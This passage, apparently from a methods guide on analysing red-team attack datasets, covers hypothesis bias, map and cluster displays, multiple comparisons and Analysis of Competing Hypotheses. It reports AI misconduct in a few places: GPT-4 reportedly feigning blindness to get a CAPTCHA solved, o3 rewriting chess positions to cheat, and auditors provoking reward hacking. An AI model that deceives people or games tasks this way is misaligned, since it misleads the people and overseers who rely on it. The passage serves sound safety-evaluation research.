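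The study is small, and it did not measure confirmation bias. The students could not search for contrary cases, and some said they wanted to see more photos to check their ideas. The 20-point threshold is demanding, so some "incorrect" hypotheses may have described smaller but real weaknesses. Still, about half of the testable hypotheses were wrong by that standard, which is a good reason to treat a pattern found in failures as a guess until someone tests it on new data.

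Many debugging tools make a hypothesis harder to test by retrieving the examples most similar to those that support it. Johnson and colleagues propose retrieving counterexamples instead. If an analyst suspects that the model is vulnerable to translation attacks, for example, a tool could show translation attempts that the model refused.

### Whether to begin without a hypothesis

Because hypotheses can be unreliable, an analyst might prefer to explore the data without one. *A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) argues that having a specific hypothesis can prevent people from noticing anything else. Yanai and Lercher gave students an invented dataset with the body mass index and daily step count of 1,786 people. Plotting steps against body mass index produced a picture of a waving gorilla. One group of students had three hypotheses to test, for example that women who walked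 more had a lower body mass index, and then had to say what else they could conclude. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the data.

Of the 19 students with hypotheses, 5 (26%) found the gorilla, compared with 9 of the 14 (64%) without. Yanai and Lercher describe the second group as almost five times more likely to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. The proportions differ by a factor of about 2.4.

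The evidence is modest because the study had only 33 students. In Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*, Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau calculated that the results were about six times as likely if having a hypothesis makes people miss the gorilla as if it makes no difference. Someone who started out considering the two possibilities equally likely should end up 86% confident that the effect is real.

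Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *The data-hypothesis relationship*, object that nobody explores data without hypotheses. Even a vague expectation about what might be interesting guides what people measure and notice, as does their choice of statistical tool. They also argue that missing the gorilla was not a scientific failure, because the gorilla had nothing to do with health. They compare it to a meteorologist overlooking a gorilla-shaped cloud. In their view, many of the greatest insights came from scientists who knew what to look for because they started with a theory. For instance, physicists detected gravitational waves because they knew from theory what instruments to build.

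In *The data-hypothesis conversation*, Yanai and Lercher (2021) reply that their critics use "hypothesis" too broadly, for almost any thought. They use the word for an idea someone sets out to test, and they agree that exploration requires background knowledge. The gorilla was simply a way to tell whether students had plotted the data. In their account, science alternates between exploring data for ideas and testing those ideas, and neither always comes first.

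The gorilla was also more relevant than Felin and colleagues acknowledge. A student who saw it would have realized that the data were fake, which made all three assigned hypotheses pointless to test. An attack dataset can contain a similar surprise, such as one person having written most of the attempts in a category. An analyst who goes straight to comparing success rates may never notice this, but a simple chart of attempts per attacker would show it.

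Felin and colleagues are right, however, that an analyst cannot read an attack dataset without expectations, since even its harm categories reflect someone's theory of what could go wrong. The experiment supports the narrower advice to look at the whole dataset before concentrating on one claim.

Expertise may not protect people from this kind of narrowing. In an experiment reported in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, fingerprint examiners and novices compared prints, one of which had a gorilla across most of it. Nine of 20 novices noticed the gorilla, but only 2 of 20 experts did. When the gorilla was small, 6 experts and 4 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experts may have concentrated on the fine details that matter in their work, as an experienced reader of transcripts might concentrate on familiar attack techniques.

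### Different readings of the same evidence

People who look at identical evidence may interpret it according to their expectations. Yanai and Lercher (2021), in *Novel predictions arise from contradictions*, asked 171 computer science students whether they expected wealth and happiness to rise together, then showed them all the same chart of invented data. In the chart, wealthier people were less happy overall but happier within each age group.

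When asked whether the data suggested that wealth leads to happiness, 42 of the 119 students who had expected a positive relationship said yes (35%), compared with 7 of the 52 who had expected a negative one (13%). The students already held their expectations before the experiment, so another difference between the groups could explain part of the gap. Expectations also had a limited effect, since most students who expected a positive relationship did not report one.

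Simpson's paradox is a pattern that reverses when someone divides the data into groups, and it could easily occur in an attack dataset. For example, attackers might mainly use translation when they ask about weapons, a topic on which the model is well defended.

| Topic | Success rate with translation | Success rate without translation |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3% (270 of 9,000) | 2% (20 of 1,000) |
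| Insults | 20% (200 of 1,000) | 15% (1,350 of 9,000) |
| Both | 4.7% (470 of 10,000) | 13.7% (1,370 of 10,000) |

Both sets of figures are correct, so an analyst who believes that translation helps attackers can cite the results for either topic, and one who doubts it can cite the total. The comparison within topics is better here because attackers who used translation made harder requests. But an analyst whose view the total supports has no incentive to break it down. Likewise, the equal success rates of 10% in the earlier example might conceal a real difference between languages within each topic.

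The questions analysts ask also affect how they interpret the data. In experiments that Klayman and Ha discuss, participants chose interview questions to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose questions such as what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question similarly, so the answers are weak evidence, but they sound like confirmation. In later experiments, people chose more informative questions when those were available. An analyst who asks how flattery helped in a successful attack makes a similar mistake, because they can find an answer in almost any transcript that contains flattery.

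### Keeping a belief despite contrary evidence

It is often reasonable to keep a hypothesis after one contrary result. If an experiment appeared to violate the conservation of energy, physicists would look for a fault in the experiment. Similarly, a transcript that contradicts a claimed weakness may be mislabeled. Analysts show confirmation bias when they check the labels of contrary transcripts but not those of supporting ones.

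Explaining away contrary evidence can have a large effect on an analyst's belief. Suppose an analyst is 80% confident in a weakness, which is odds of 4 to 1, and then finds three independent pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the weakness is not real as if it is. The odds should fall to 4 to 27, or 13% confidence. If the analyst explains away two of the three, the odds fall only to 4 to 3, or 57%. The analyst is less confident than before and may feel open-minded, but still thinks the claim is more likely true than false.

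Analysts can also protect a claim by redefining it. If they find that attempts in other languages succeed no more often than those in English, they might look only at attempts in rare languages, or at attempts that mix two languages. Each new definition may be sensible, but if each has a 5% chance of producing a false pattern, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false pattern in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Yanai and Lercher warn that people tend to stop analysing as soon as the expected result appears, so analysts often report the last definition they tried.

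Yanai and Lercher recommend testing several hypotheses against each other, an approach that the physicist John Platt called strong inference and that also underlies Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). An analyst with a rival hypothesis in mind can count contrary evidence as support for it instead of explaining that evidence away. For example, refusals that the analyst would otherwise blame on clumsy attackers might count in favour of the hypothesis that translation makes no difference. But as Yanai and Lercher acknowledge, people often don't know at first what the best rivals are, and thinking of them takes deliberate effort.

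### What a single transcript can establish

Much public discussion of AI risk relies on individual transcripts. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute criticize this practice in research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

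In one famous case, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers took this as an invented phrase, but they had not counted how often she combined signs in ways that made no sense. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and analysed every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right signs, and enthusiasm for research on ape language collapsed.

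Summerfield and colleagues see a similar problem in a story about GPT-4. In a test before its 2023 release, the model reportedly pretended to be blind so that a TaskRabbit worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the web browser for the model. Because the full transcript is not public, outsiders cannot tell whether the researcher also encouraged the lie.

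They also criticize how researchers interpret results. In one study of AI models playing chess against a strong program, the researchers defined cheating to include unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might simply have played badly. They accept the claim of cheating for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. DeepSeek R1 tried this in 8%.

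They suspect that researchers who worry about dangerous AI are prone to see it in ambiguous behaviour. This is plausible, but they infer the bias from the researchers' motives and do not measure it. The same reasoning would apply to analysts who work for a model's developer and would prefer to find nothing. They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurred, and in what circumstances, alongside any striking example, which is sound advice whatever anyone's motives are.

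Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who worked on four of the papers cited in the critique, welcomed it and agreed that claims about how likely a behaviour is require controls. But Hubinger defended single cases as early evidence that a behaviour is possible. If a behaviour is so sophisticated that it could hardly occur by accident, one clear demonstration may show that a model is capable of it. Red teaming needs controls even less when it aims to refute a universal claim, such as that a model always follows its developer's rules.

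The two positions are largely compatible because they concern different kinds of weakness claim. One genuine transcript can prove that a weakness exists, and waiting for a reliable estimate of how often it occurs could delay an important warning. But the GPT-4 story shows that even a claim that a weakness exists needs the complete record, because what a transcript proves depends on what the people involved did. If a researcher suggested lying, for example, the transcript doesn't show that the model would think of it unaided.

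### Passing a hypothesis to a machine analyst

Analysts can now pass their expectations on to the AI systems that read or create transcripts for them. An analyst who suspects a weakness might tell a scanner to "find cases where translation helped the attacker". The scanner would then look only for successes that involve translation, leaving out failed attempts with translation and all attempts without it. It would also have to judge what caused each success, which is rarely clear from a single transcript. A more neutral instruction would be to record, for every attempt, whether it involved translation and, as a separate task, whether it succeeded.

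An instruction can bias results even when it doesn't ask for a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents datasets and questions that human researchers disagree on, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent's instructions included a short paragraph stating a belief on one side of the debate, followed by a request to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, tried 100 statistical models over ten rounds, and chose one to report.

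On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reached different conclusions from the same data. On immigration, the gap between the two sides was 72% as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. The agents' gap was close to zero in the first round and grew as they chose what to try next, which corresponds to biased search. It widened again when they selected a result to report.

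The agents also interpreted results in biased ways in their notes. Two agents found nearly the same negative relationship between immigration and support for welfare. The one with anti-immigration instructions treated it as a consistent finding, while the one with pro-immigration instructions attributed it to differences between countries and planned further adjustments. Either response could be defensible on its own.

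Reading the final reports would not have exposed the problem. An AI reviewer found no major errors in 137 of the 160 reports (86%), and most human reviewers approved 31 of a sample of 40, although the reviewers often disagreed with each other. The opposing conclusions came mainly from different choices among acceptable methods. When the researchers shuffled the immigration data to remove any real relationship, the agents still disagreed in the expected direction, and the gap was about 40% of its original size.

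An analysis team could use this check by shuffling the success labels in an attack dataset and rerunning the agent with the same instructions. Any weakness the agent then reports must come from chance or from its own choices. The effect may differ in size for transcripts, because the agents in the study analysed survey, health and biological data, and their instructions stated beliefs more openly than a typical scanner prompt does. But an agent reading attacks also makes many choices, such as what counts as translation and which topics to compare.

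Miao and colleagues propose measuring how unusual a reported result is among all the results that acceptable analyses could have produced. Their m-value is twice the share of those analyses that give a result at least as extreme in the same direction. If only 2% of reasonable definitions of a translation attack gave a success rate at least as high as the reported one, the m-value would be 0.04, which would be grounds to suspect selective reporting. Each run of 100 analyses cost about $1.68. The m-value depends on which agents and instructions generate the comparison set.

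Other AI systems both create and analyse the evidence. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied Petri, a tool in which one model (the auditor) invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another (the target), and further models score the result from 1 to 10. They tested whether extra material would help the auditor. For reward hacking (here, using unintended workarounds on impossible coding tasks), they gave some auditors a related benchmark's abstract and transcripts of the target on that benchmark.

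Scores rose for all four combinations of auditor and target, with the average increasing from 1.7 to 6.1 when GPT-5.6 Sol audited Grok 4.5. The abstract alone produced most of the rise, so a short description of the expected behaviour apparently mattered more than the evidence of how the target had behaved. The effect disappeared when the researchers used another team's description of reward hacking and scored the results the same way. Giving auditors a real codebase lowered scores in some combinations, with the average falling from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok 4.5 audited itself. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours in the study, harmful compliance and sycophancy.

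These results show that a score from an automated audit depends partly on what someone told the auditor. They don't prove that the auditors were biased, because the abstract may have taught them a better way to provoke a real weakness, in which case the lower scores were misleading. If a team suspects reward hacking, describes it to an auditor and adds the resulting transcripts to its dataset, the behaviour will probably look more common there than it did before. A later analyst who has the transcripts but not the instructions could easily mistake the increase for independent confirmation of the team's suspicion.

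## Maps, clusters and transcript viewers: how displays steer judgement

An analyst who cannot read a whole attack dataset may start with a map of it, on which each dot is a transcript and similar transcripts usually lie close together. Ganguli and colleagues drew such a map of their attacks and named its clusters by hand. A map can help people notice patterns they would miss in a list. But analysts may base claims about a model's weaknesses on clumps, colours and gaps that partly reflect how someone built the map.

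### From transcripts to a map

Making a map usually takes four steps. In the first, a language model converts each transcript into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Software then compares two texts by the angle between their embeddings, A and B:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B is found by multiplying the numbers in the same position in each list and adding the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the arrows the two lists represent in space. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

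The choice of text to embed affects which conversations appear close together on a map. *JailbreakHunter* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The tool combines all of a user's messages in a conversation into one embedding and leaves out the model's responses. Two conversations therefore appear close together if the users wrote similar things, even if the model refused one user and helped the other. A map made from the responses might put all the refusals together, whatever the users had asked for.

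In the second step, a program reduces the several hundred numbers to two, which give each transcript a position on a flat map. Jin and colleagues use a common method called UMAP, which is designed to keep each item close to its nearest neighbours. Some distortion is unavoidable. For example, a flat map can't accurately show four transcripts that are all equally different from each other, because at most three points on a plane can be the same distance apart. If the four were placed at the corners of a square, the two diagonal pairs would look 41% further apart than the other four pairs.

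The third step is to draw boundaries around groups, either by eye or with a clustering algorithm. An algorithm needs a setting, such as the number of clusters or their minimum size, and this setting affects where the model looks weak. For example, one setting might put 400 attempts with 32 successes in a single cluster, with a success rate of 8%. A finer setting might split them into four clusters of 100 with success rates of 14%, 8%, 6% and 4%, and an analyst would probably investigate the one at 14%.

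Finally, somebody reads a few transcripts from each cluster and gives it a name.

### Distance, size and empty space

Close neighbours on such a map usually have similar wording or topics, but long distances are much less informative. If the translation cluster is twice as far from the insults as from the weapons, translation attacks do not necessarily have more to do with weapons. Running UMAP again with different settings or a different random start could change the arrangement.

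Each dot is an attempted attack, whether or not it succeeded, so the number of dots in a cluster reflects what attackers chose to try rather than where the model is weak. The area a cluster covers is an even poorer guide to the model's weaknesses, because UMAP adjusts for local density and may spread out a tight group of near-copies.

A gap on the map may mean that nobody tried the attacks that would have filled it, or only that the program pushed two groups apart. Analysts can easily mistake a gap for evidence that the model is safe. But attacks that the model resisted leave no gap, because failed attempts also appear on the map unless somebody has filtered them out.

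Naming a cluster can make these display choices look like findings. An analyst might read 20 transcripts from a cluster of 400, see that 12 involve translation, and call the cluster "translation attacks". If that share holds for the whole cluster, 160 of its transcripts don't involve translation. If the dataset contains 1,500 translation attempts, the cluster includes only 240, or 16%. A report that gave the cluster's success rate as the success rate of translation attacks would really be giving the rate for one region of the map. To find the rate for translation attacks, the analyst would need to define translation in words and apply that definition to transcripts from everywhere on the map.

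Language models can now do the labelling, but someone still has to tell them what to look for. *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool in which a model splits responses into fragments, labels what each fragment does, and groups fragments with similar labels on a map. In the paper's example, a response explaining the immune system to a young child describes cells shooting microscopic guns. The tool labels this fragment "personification" when the user asks about engagement and "war-related imagery" when the user asks about suitability for the child's age. The same words can therefore count as a strength or a weakness, depending on what the user asks about.

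Kim and colleagues suggest that a developer can conclude from a large cluster of war imagery that the model relies on it too much. That conclusion also requires knowing how many responses the developer collected and what the prompts asked for. In their test with ten practitioners, people using the tool found 48% more cases where they disagreed with the automated evaluation, or where it was inconsistent, than people who saw only overall scores and explanations. This is good evidence that breaking up the text helps people check the automated evaluation, but weaker evidence that the clusters lead to correct conclusions about the model.

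### What JailbreakHunter leaves out

Jin and colleagues' tool is one of the closest published examples of an interface for reading attack datasets, although they used it on conversations from public chatbots, where only some users were trying to break the rules. The conversations came from two collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M, which has a million conversations, and WildChat, which has more than 500,000.

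An analyst first filters the conversations, then examines them at three levels. At the group level, a map displays the remaining conversations alongside 666 previously collected jailbreak prompts. Contour lines mark the dense regions, keywords describe them, and coloured borders indicate attack success rates. At the conversation level, a thumbnail shows each turn as a row and marks messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as harmful. At the turn level, the analyst can compare a message with the five most similar known jailbreaks.

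The filter matters most for claims about a model's weaknesses. In the first of two case studies, a safety researcher kept only English conversations with GPT-4 that the moderation tool had flagged, which reduced the million conversations to 399. In one region of the resulting map, 25 of the 28 conversations (89%) counted as successful attacks. But the filter had probably removed many similar attempts that the model refused, since a refusal would stay only if the tool had flagged the user's own words. If the filter had removed 500 such attempts, the success rate with them included would have been 25 out of 528, or about 5%.

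In the second case study, another researcher filtered for conversations in which the model first refused and later produced flagged content, which left 503 conversations. All of them counted as successes by definition, so every occupied region of the map had a success rate of 100%. The filter suited the researcher's goal of finding examples, but the map could not show which approaches worked more often.

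Two design decisions could also mislead an analyst who did not know about them. The tool gives regions with no conversations a success rate of zero, so on its colour scale from green (0%) to red (100%), an untested region can look the same as one where every attack failed. The tool also counts a conversation as a success if the moderation tool flagged any of the model's responses, which gives long conversations more chances to count. If the moderation tool wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, a harmless conversation with 50 responses would have a 39% chance of being counted as a successful attack (1 − 0.99⁵⁰).

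Nine researchers who work with language models, two of whom had advised on the tool's design, tried it and gave their opinions. All of them found jailbreaks, and eight agreed that the tool made this easy. Jin and colleagues did not compare the tool with a simpler one or measure how many jailbreaks people missed, and they call for larger and more varied tests. Their evidence shows that experts can find examples with the map and like using it, but not whether experts judge correctly how common or serious those examples are.

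The first researcher also concluded that the prompt in the case study belonged to a distinct class, because it did not closely match any of the 666 known prompts. An internet search then found the same prompt in an earlier paper. The prompt had looked new only because the reference collection did not include it.

### Displays that keep the full text

Showing the text itself is one way to avoid misleading summaries. Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, argue that turning documents into dots or word clouds determines in advance which differences a reader can see. They interviewed eight people who build or study language model systems, and all eight read outputs by hand because automatic scores did not predict what worked for their purposes.

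Their interface prints every response in full. It can highlight phrases that several responses share, or words that are unusual in one of them. It can also find sentences with similar wording in similar positions, and either give them the same colour or list them together. An analyst could use this, for example, to see where one refusal departs from the standard wording.

Gero and colleagues tested the interface on 24 graduate students, comparing it with a plain list of responses in collapsible groups. When the students had to choose and edit one of nine draft emails, the two interfaces led to similar results. When they had to list differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 based on 25 responses from each, they listed more with the new interface. They also spent longer on the task with it (9.7 minutes, compared with 8.8), which may explain part of the gain.

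The researchers counted how many differences people listed, not how many were real. With only 25 responses per model to a single request, some apparent differences could be due to chance. The interface may therefore have led people to list more real differences, more false ones, or both.

The display still influences readers even when it shows the full text. One student skipped the rest of a sentence after seeing that it had the same colour as an earlier one. This saves time but could be risky in an attack dataset, where two sentences may match except for one dangerous detail. In a separate set of case studies, a legal user found it hard to judge sentences that the interface had separated from their context.

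The approach suits tens or hundreds of responses, so it could complement a map of 40,000 transcripts but cannot replace it. An analyst can draw a random sample from a cluster and read the whole sample before naming the cluster. In one of the case studies, a journalism user saw a prompt fail once in 50 responses, which someone reading only five would probably have missed.

### Patterns that come from looking many times

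A map invites many comparisons, which carry the same risk as redefining a claim until a pattern appears. In a hypothetical dataset, 100 clusters each contain 100 attempts, and the true success rate is 5% everywhere. The chance that any one cluster will have ten or more successes, at least double the true rate, is only 2.8%. But the chance that at least one of the 100 will is:

1 − 0.972¹⁰⁰ ≈ 94%

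An analyst who scans the map for the brightest cluster will therefore almost certainly find an apparent weakness, although the model is no weaker there than anywhere else. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem.

To see how often people draw false conclusions from charts, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, asked 28 people to explore artificial data with interactive charts and note anything they discovered. Each person received data about either shopping or sleep, with 300 or 1,000 records. Because the researchers had generated the data, they could work out which discoveries were true.

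In *Towards Accessible Data Analysis* (Zgraggen, 2018), participants reported 155 findings. The per-person averages add up to 119 claims that a pattern existed, of which 91 were false. The false discovery rate (the share of such claims that were false) averaged 74% across participants. Only one of the 36 claims that a pattern did not exist was wrong. Larger datasets did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

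The researchers then converted each finding into a statistical test and checked it in three ways. All three used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which makes the standard of proof stricter as the number of comparisons grows. Each comparison has a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if only chance is at work. The procedure sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank *i* that satisfies the following condition, and accepts every result up to that rank:

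p-value at rank *i* ≤ (*i* / *m*) × 0.05

| Check on the participants' findings | False discovery rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 38% |
| Same data, counting only reported findings | 11% | 92% |
| Same data, counting every comparison | 6% | 97% |
| New data | 5% | 96% |

The two checks give different results on the same data because of comparisons that people made but did not report. The researchers used video, eye tracking and interviews to identify 620 of these, or about 22 per person. If an analyst looks at 100 clusters and reports one with a p-value of 0.002, that result passes easily when *m* is 1. It fails when *m* is 100 and no other cluster stands out, because the p-value would then have to be 0.0005 or less.

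The 74% figure would not carry over directly to attack datasets, because it depends on how many real patterns there are to find, and these data contained few. The researchers built in half as many relationships as there were attributes, according to Garg and Wang (2022) in *Human-in-the-loop Data Analytics*. The sleep data had ten attributes, so about five of the 45 possible pairs had a real relationship. Random claims would have been wrong about 89% of the time, so the participants probably did better than guessing. About a quarter of them also said they would want to verify a finding with a statistical test, which suggests they regarded some of their claims as provisional.

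Analysts of transcripts have an advantage over these participants because they can read the cases behind a pattern. They may find that the labels are wrong or that one attacker wrote everything in the cluster. But they can't tell from reading whether the cluster stands out by chance, because the successes in it are genuine even if it does. To check this, they need new attempts or a statistical correction that accounts for every cluster they looked at.

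Better charts can prevent some false discoveries. *Odds and insights* tested several ways of displaying uncertainty in a crowdsourced experiment with incentives that rewarded caution. Some of the displays led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction for multiple comparisons, but participants did not control errors as well as the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Zgraggen also extended a charting tool to test filtered charts automatically against the whole dataset. But software cannot easily tell which comparison a person is making, because one person might compare averages in a chart where another compares shapes or rankings.

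### Measuring where an analyst has looked

Software can record which items an analyst opens. In 2017, Emily Wall and colleagues proposed using such logs to detect possible bias during the analysis. Their coverage measure shows whether the analyst has examined fewer different items than expected, and their distribution measure shows whether those items resemble the dataset as a whole.

For coverage, the comparison is with a person who picks items at random and may pick the same one twice. With *N* items and *k* interactions, the expected number of different items is:

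expected = *N* × [1 − (1 − 1/*N*)ᵏ]

coverage score = 1 − (different items examined / expected)

The score cannot go below 0, and a score close to 1 means that the person keeps returning to a few items.

In a hypothetical map of 1,000 transcripts, 200 involve translation, 300 involve role-play and 500 involve neither. An analyst clicks on transcripts 200 times but opens only 60 different ones. Random clicking would have opened about 181, so the coverage score is 1 − 60/181, or 0.67.

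The distribution measure uses a standard statistical test. If the 200 clicks matched the dataset, there would be 40 on translation, 60 on role-play and 100 on the rest. The analyst's actual clicks are 70, 60 and 70. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared gaps, each divided by the expected number:

(70 − 40)²/40 + (60 − 60)²/60 + (70 − 100)²/100 = 31.5

The score is 1 minus the p-value, and here the score is almost exactly 1. After only 20 clicks in the same proportions, it would have been 0.79. The score therefore reflects how strong the evidence is that attention is uneven, not how uneven it is. A long session can score close to 1 even if the imbalance is too small to matter.

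High scores do not prove bias, because there can be good reasons to read unevenly. Wesslen and colleagues argue more generally that some apparent biases are a sensible way to save effort. Uneven reading can also make statistical sense. If reviewers reject half of the success labels on the 200 translation transcripts but only 2% of those on the other 800, an analyst can learn more by checking the translation labels. The standard formula divides a sample between groups in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its outcomes, which gives 200 × 0.5 = 100 for translation and 800 × 0.14 = 112 for the rest. The best plan for estimating the overall error rate would therefore spend 47% of the reading on 20% of the transcripts, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Such a plan would score as biased on Wall's distribution measure.

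Low scores do not prove fairness either, because an analyst could open transcripts in perfect proportion and still explain away every refusal. The logs are most useful when an analyst compares them with a reading plan written beforehand.

Wall and colleagues later tested whether people choose more evenly when they can see which options they have already examined. In *Left, Right, and Gender* (2021), participants picked a committee of ten fictitious politicians to review an abortion law in the US state of Georgia. Some saw politicians change colour on a chart as they examined them. Some saw a summary afterwards that compared the politicians they had examined with the full set. The results were inconclusive on whether these displays reduced bias in the choices. There was mixed evidence that the displays, particularly the summary, made people more aware of possible biases.

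The task involved political preferences, which people may be happy to keep even after noticing them. An analyst who learns that half of their clicks went to one cluster has less reason to defend that pattern, so the summary might affect transcript reading more. Nobody appears to have tested this. One expert who tried JailbreakHunter asked for a history of inspected conversations, but the purpose was to avoid reading the same ones twice.

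### Reading a single long record

An analyst who has chosen a transcript can still misread it, especially if it records dozens of actions by an AI agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports three studies of how people check such records, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which carries out tasks in a web browser and lists its steps, with summaries and screenshots.

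In one task from the first study, participants used the agent to find out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 final answers were wrong. The most common problem, which happened six times, was that the agent could not find the child price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the correct answer. In another task, a participant believed a log that listed three items in a shopping cart when the browser showed two.

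The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps explain the flowchart's poor result. A plausible sequence of steps can still contain a mistake, which is harder to see in a flowchart than the sequence itself.

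For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full record and linked each entry to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both this display and the original one to judge answers, half of which were wrong.

| Result | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
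| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is 37 correct judgements out of 48 instead of 35. The study was too small to rule out a substantial improvement or a modest decline. The gain in speed is also uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval includes no change. The evidence for a rise in misplaced confidence is slightly stronger, because its interval only just excludes zero. Wesslen and colleagues also found a similar pattern in an experiment with news accounts, where example videos raised confidence without improving accuracy.

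The study's participants knew what a correct answer required and could redo the task in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. Analysts reading an old attack usually can't return to the same website or model. Serious failures are also far rarer in many attack datasets than wrong answers were in the study, and that rarity could lead analysts to miss even more.

The green ticks in the new display may have added to the false confidence. A tick appeared beside each requirement that the agent had met according to its own record, even if the record was wrong. One participant said the tick made the system look 100% confident. A transcript viewer that places a scanner's checklist above the conversation could create the same problem, because the analyst would see the scanner's verdict before the evidence.

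## Analysis of Competing Hypotheses: the procedure and its arithmetic

An unusually high success rate in one cluster of attacks may mean that the model has a real weakness, that the grader mislabeled harmless responses, or that one prolific attacker reused a wording that works. An analyst who settles on one of these explanations too early will tend to find support for it. Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) is a written procedure for comparing all the explanations against the same evidence. It is among the best-known structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased.

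### From the CIA to standard training

Richards Heuer, a CIA officer, developed ACH. In 1975 a neighbour suggested that Heuer join a CIA unit that developed methods for political analysis and forecasting, according to the agency's obituary, *Remembering Richards J Heuer*. In the talk *The Future of "Alternative Analysis"*, Heuer (2007) says ACH originated more than 20 years earlier as a way to analyse deception. The general idea is much older. The forum essay *Bayes' Law is About Multiple Hypothesis Testing* links it to T. C. Chamberlin's 1897 method of multiple working hypotheses.

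Structured techniques were mostly optional until the intelligence failures behind the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the mistaken belief before the 2003 invasion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded with the *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*, which requires a process to ensure that agencies conduct "alternative analysis" where appropriate. The law also calls this "red-team analysis", meaning a challenge to the conclusions of an intelligence report, not an attack on a computer system. It doesn't mention structured techniques or ACH, although some accounts credit it with making structured techniques compulsory.

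Governments then promoted particular methods themselves, including ACH, which appears in an American handbook from 2009 and a British one from 2013 (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019, *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*).

*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 report by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organization RAND, describes three families of techniques. Diagnostic techniques, including ACH, make assumptions and arguments easier to inspect. Contrarian techniques challenge the current view, for example by having someone play devil's advocate. Analysts use imaginative techniques, such as brainstorming, to look for new perspectives and scenarios.

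### Listing the explanations and the evidence

Heuer (1999) sets out eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. To illustrate them, suppose a dataset contains 40,000 attempts with a success rate of 5%. One cluster has 400 attempts and 120 recorded successes, a rate of 30%.

Step 1 is to list the possible hypotheses, preferably in a group whose members think differently. ACH cannot identify the right answer if nobody puts it on the list, and Heuer cites research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. In this case the team lists three:

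- Real weakness: the approach works on this model in many wordings and for many attackers.
- Grader error: most of the recorded successes did not break the rules.
- One template: the successes are genuine but depend on one attacker's wording, and other versions of the approach mostly fail.

The exact definitions matter because a template that works also exposes a narrow weakness. Without the words "in many wordings", the first and third explanations could both be true.

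A 5% success rate would produce about 20 successes in 400 independent attempts, so chance cannot plausibly explain 120, even if the team has looked at 100 clusters. Heuer would call the chance hypothesis disproved, because there is positive evidence against it. If nobody has checked the labels, grader error is merely unproven, so it should stay on the list.

Heuer illustrates the difference with India's nuclear tests in 1998. American analysts had reported no indication that India would test soon, but India had reason to hide its preparations, because the United States had spotted similar ones in 1995 and 1996 and pressured it into cancelling. Heuer advises analysts to ask whether they could expect to see evidence for something if it were true before writing that there is none.

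Step 2 is to list the evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis, including the analyst's own assumptions. Analysts should also look for missing evidence that they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true. If the model has a real weakness, other attackers who tried the same approach should have succeeded too. If the grader was wrong, a second reader should reject most of the recorded successes. The team counts the other attackers' results and has a second reader judge 20 randomly chosen successes without seeing the labels.

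### Building and refining the matrix

In step 3, the analyst puts the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how consistent each item is with each hypothesis. Heuer does not require a particular notation but suggests pluses and minuses or letters. Later versions use a scale from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent), with 0 for neutral or irrelevant evidence.

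| Evidence | Real weakness | Grader error | One template |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recorded success rate is 30%, against 5% overall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The most severe transcript contains working instructions for a poison | 1 | 1 | 1 |
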